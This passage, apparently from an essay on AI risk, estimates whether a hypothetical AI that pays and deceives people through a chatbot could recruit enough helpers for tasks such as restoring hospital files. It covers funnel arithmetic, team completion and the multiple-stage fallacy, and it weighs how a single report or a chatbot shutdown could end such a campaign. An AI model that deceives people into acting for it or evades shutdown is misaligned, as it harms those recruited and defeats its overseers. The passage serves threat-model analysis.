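The hard task thus has a median of 0.1 successes and a mean of 1.4. The mean is correct as a long-run average over many such uncertain cases, but in any one case there is about a seven in eight chance that the true figure is lower. The factor of 14 between them is somewhat too large for real stage rates, because a lognormal curve allows a small chance of rates above 100%.

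### The chance of at least one success

A person who needs one set of files restored does not benefit much from a second volunteer. For such a task, what counts is the chance that somebody succeeds. If many people each have a small, independent chance of success and the expected number of successes is N, the chance that all of them fail is about e^(−N). The chance of at least one success is therefore

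1 − e^(−N)

A campaign that would produce one useful action on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one, since some campaigns produce two or three and others produce none. With the 14 expected in the opening calculation, the chance of producing none is less than one in a million.

That last figure is believable only if the rates are exactly right. If p₁ is really 0.5% instead of 5%, the whole campaign does ten times worse, so the error affects everyone at once. The correct method is to work out the chance of success for each possible set of rates and then take the average. This table does so for a spread of one order of magnitude:

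| Median expected number | Chance of success if the rates are exact | Chance with uncertain rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 63% | 58% |
| 14 | over 99.9999% | 89% |

Uncertainty raises the chance that at least one person completes the task when the middle estimate is well below one, because that estimate may be too low, and lowers it when the estimate is well above one. For the hard task, 25% is the better answer. Putting the mean of 1.4 into the formula would give about 76%, which is much too high because most of that mean comes from a few cases with many successes. For the easy task, the chance that nobody completes it is still only about one in a thousand.

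Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) used this reasoning in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to ask why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. People who expect to find them often estimate how many exist by multiplying the number of stars by a chain of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life begins. In the paper's simplest example, nine unknown factors could each be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting each to its average of 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from that range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

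The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but in the second, half of the draws give fewer than about nine, and a few very large draws raise the average. Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they recombined published estimates of each factor. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median 100, yet there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one.

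Our funnel has fewer factors and narrower ranges than theirs, so the effect is milder. Even so, getting any helpers is less certain than an expected 14 suggests, and getting none is less certain than an expected 0.1 suggests.

### Tasks that need a team

Many projects need several people with different abilities. Suppose one needs a driver, an electrician and a systems administrator, and a campaign can expect 50, 5 and 0.5 suitable people for these roles. If the roles are independent, the chance of filling all three is:

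(1 − e^(−50)) × (1 − e^(−5)) × (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 1.00 × 0.99 × 0.39 ≈ 39%

The campaign can expect 55.5 suitable people, but it will probably lack a complete team. Twice as many drivers would make no difference, but doubling the expected number of administrators to 1 would raise the chance of a complete team to 63%. If the project needed two administrators, that chance would be about 9% for the original campaign.

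These figures assume that everybody is available at the same time. A driver who loses interest in March can't help an administrator who joins in June. Long projects also have to replace people who leave, and the rare roles are the hardest to refill. But one person can sometimes fill two roles, and a team with money can hire an electrician who knows nothing about the project.

The easy task suggests one reason the sabotage groups described earlier could work in pairs and small teams. Most of their jobs needed two or three people with no particular qualifications, so almost any willing recruit could replace another.

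### Can a long chain make anything look unlikely?

Yudkowsky, whose book with Soares describes an AI that pays and deceives people, objects to this kind of estimate. In a Facebook post that others later republished, he called it the multiple-stage fallacy: someone lists the stages an outcome requires, assigns a moderate probability to each, and multiplies them into a tiny number. He thinks this can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that then happen.

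His main example is Nate Silver, a well-known election forecaster. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By the following March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at about 75%.

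Yudkowsky suspects that Silver failed to imagine how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get through the first four stages. Someone who knew Trump had got through them would expect him to do well in the next two. Even people who understand the rule find it hard to revise their beliefs enough when they have only imagined the earlier success. The analyst who applied 62% twenty times to the mail-fraud victims made a similar mistake.

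Observed rates are the best protection against this error. Records show that 84% of people who have paid a fraudster four times pay again, so nobody has to guess how such people behave. For the hard task, the 20% rate for finishing the job is a guess. A hospital administrator who has spent weeks doing favours for a stranger would be very unusual, and might finish much more often than that.

People also treat stages as compulsory when they can be skipped. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article based on the same argument, points out that Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. In the easy task, people can skip the weeks of continued compliance because an afternoon's errand can itself be the first demanding step. Leaving out that stage, p₂, raises the middle result from 1,250 to 12,500.

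People also dislike giving probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so each additional stage lowers the product, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages. For example, sustained compliance over ten weeks could be estimated as a single rate of about 10%, or as ten weekly rates of 80%, which multiply to 11%. But an estimator who thought 80% sounded overconfident and wrote 60% would get 0.6%.

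Our estimate is less exposed to this because it has only four stages. If every true rate for the hard task were twice the middle value, the result would be 16 times higher, at 1.6 per million replies. That is a large correction, but the task would still be hard. The result is low mostly because of the 0.01% for capability, which is far below a moderate probability and comes from multiplying a count of jobs by one guess.

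The post most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman defended the estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages going well, and had left out alternative routes because he thought them all very unlikely. He conceded that an early version, which he later corrected, contained so many "other" ways to fail that these alone had a 75% chance of ruining the plan. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine a run of successes, and took that as a reason to trust such estimates less.

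Kaufman then argued that two bad examples do not show that a method usually fails. He added that businesses commonly multiply stage rates to predict how many customers will buy, which he thought worked fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly. In the discussion on his Facebook page, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled the best forecasters using the method all the time.

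Neither Kaufman nor the forecaster gave any data, so this is only modest evidence for the method. The comparison with businesses is also limited, because a shop can check its prediction against the week's sales and correct a bad rate, but nobody has a record of completed campaigns by an AI looking for helpers.

The multiplication is sound, since the chance that several things all happen is always the product of the conditional chances. The objection is about the numbers people put into it. It is weak against the call centres' 7%, which is a measured rate, but fairly strong against our guesses for the hard task. The 0.1 is less reassuring if a hospital's files could be restored in some way that doesn't need an administrator among the people who comply.

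### Other routes, and failures that everyone shares

If there are several ways to reach a goal, the expected numbers of useful actions add up. Suppose three kinds of employee could each restore the files, and a campaign can expect 0.1 useful actions from each kind. The total is then 0.3, and if these rates are exact, the chance of at least one success rises from 9.5% to 26%. A route that avoids the scarce requirement helps far more, as in the earlier case of hiring a professional to repair an elevator.

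However, routes that look separate often depend on the same things. All three kinds of employee might hear from the AI through one chatbot, receive their pay from one account, and read the same newspaper story about the scheme. If there is a chance q that the campaign survives such shared dangers, the chance of success is

q × (1 − e^(−N))

For the easy task, the part in brackets is almost 1, so the chance of success is about q. If there is a 50% chance that the company running the chatbot notices and shuts the campaign down before anyone acts, the chance of success is also about 50%, and a thousand times as many replies would not improve it.

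More replies could make success less likely if a single report can end the campaign. Suppose each reply has a one in a million chance of leading to such a report, and the report always arrives before any work is finished. The campaign then has a 37% chance of surviving a million replies and almost no chance of surviving ten million. At its middle rates, the hard task needs ten million replies for one expected success, and its chance of success peaks at 3.5%, at just under a million replies. If the risk per reply were one in 100 million, the chance would peak at about 72%, at 24 million replies.

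Both risk figures are invented, and they affect the answer about as much as any of the four stage rates. The real values would depend on who receives the reports and what they can do. Thousands of reports have not stopped the sabotage in Ukraine, but a company could switch off its own chatbot the same day it received one convincing report about it.

Warnings sent to the recruits themselves seem to be much weaker. In RTI International's experiment, 28.6% of the people who received no warning paid a fraudster again during the monitoring period, compared with 26.2% of those who got a single letter from the postal inspectors and 23.5% of those who got a series of mailings. Most of these people had been paying for years, and newer recruits might listen more readily. But if a warning cuts the number of compliers by less than a fifth, it hardly affects an easy task with over a thousand expected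 successes, and it lowers the hard task's expected successes only from 0.1 to about 0.08.
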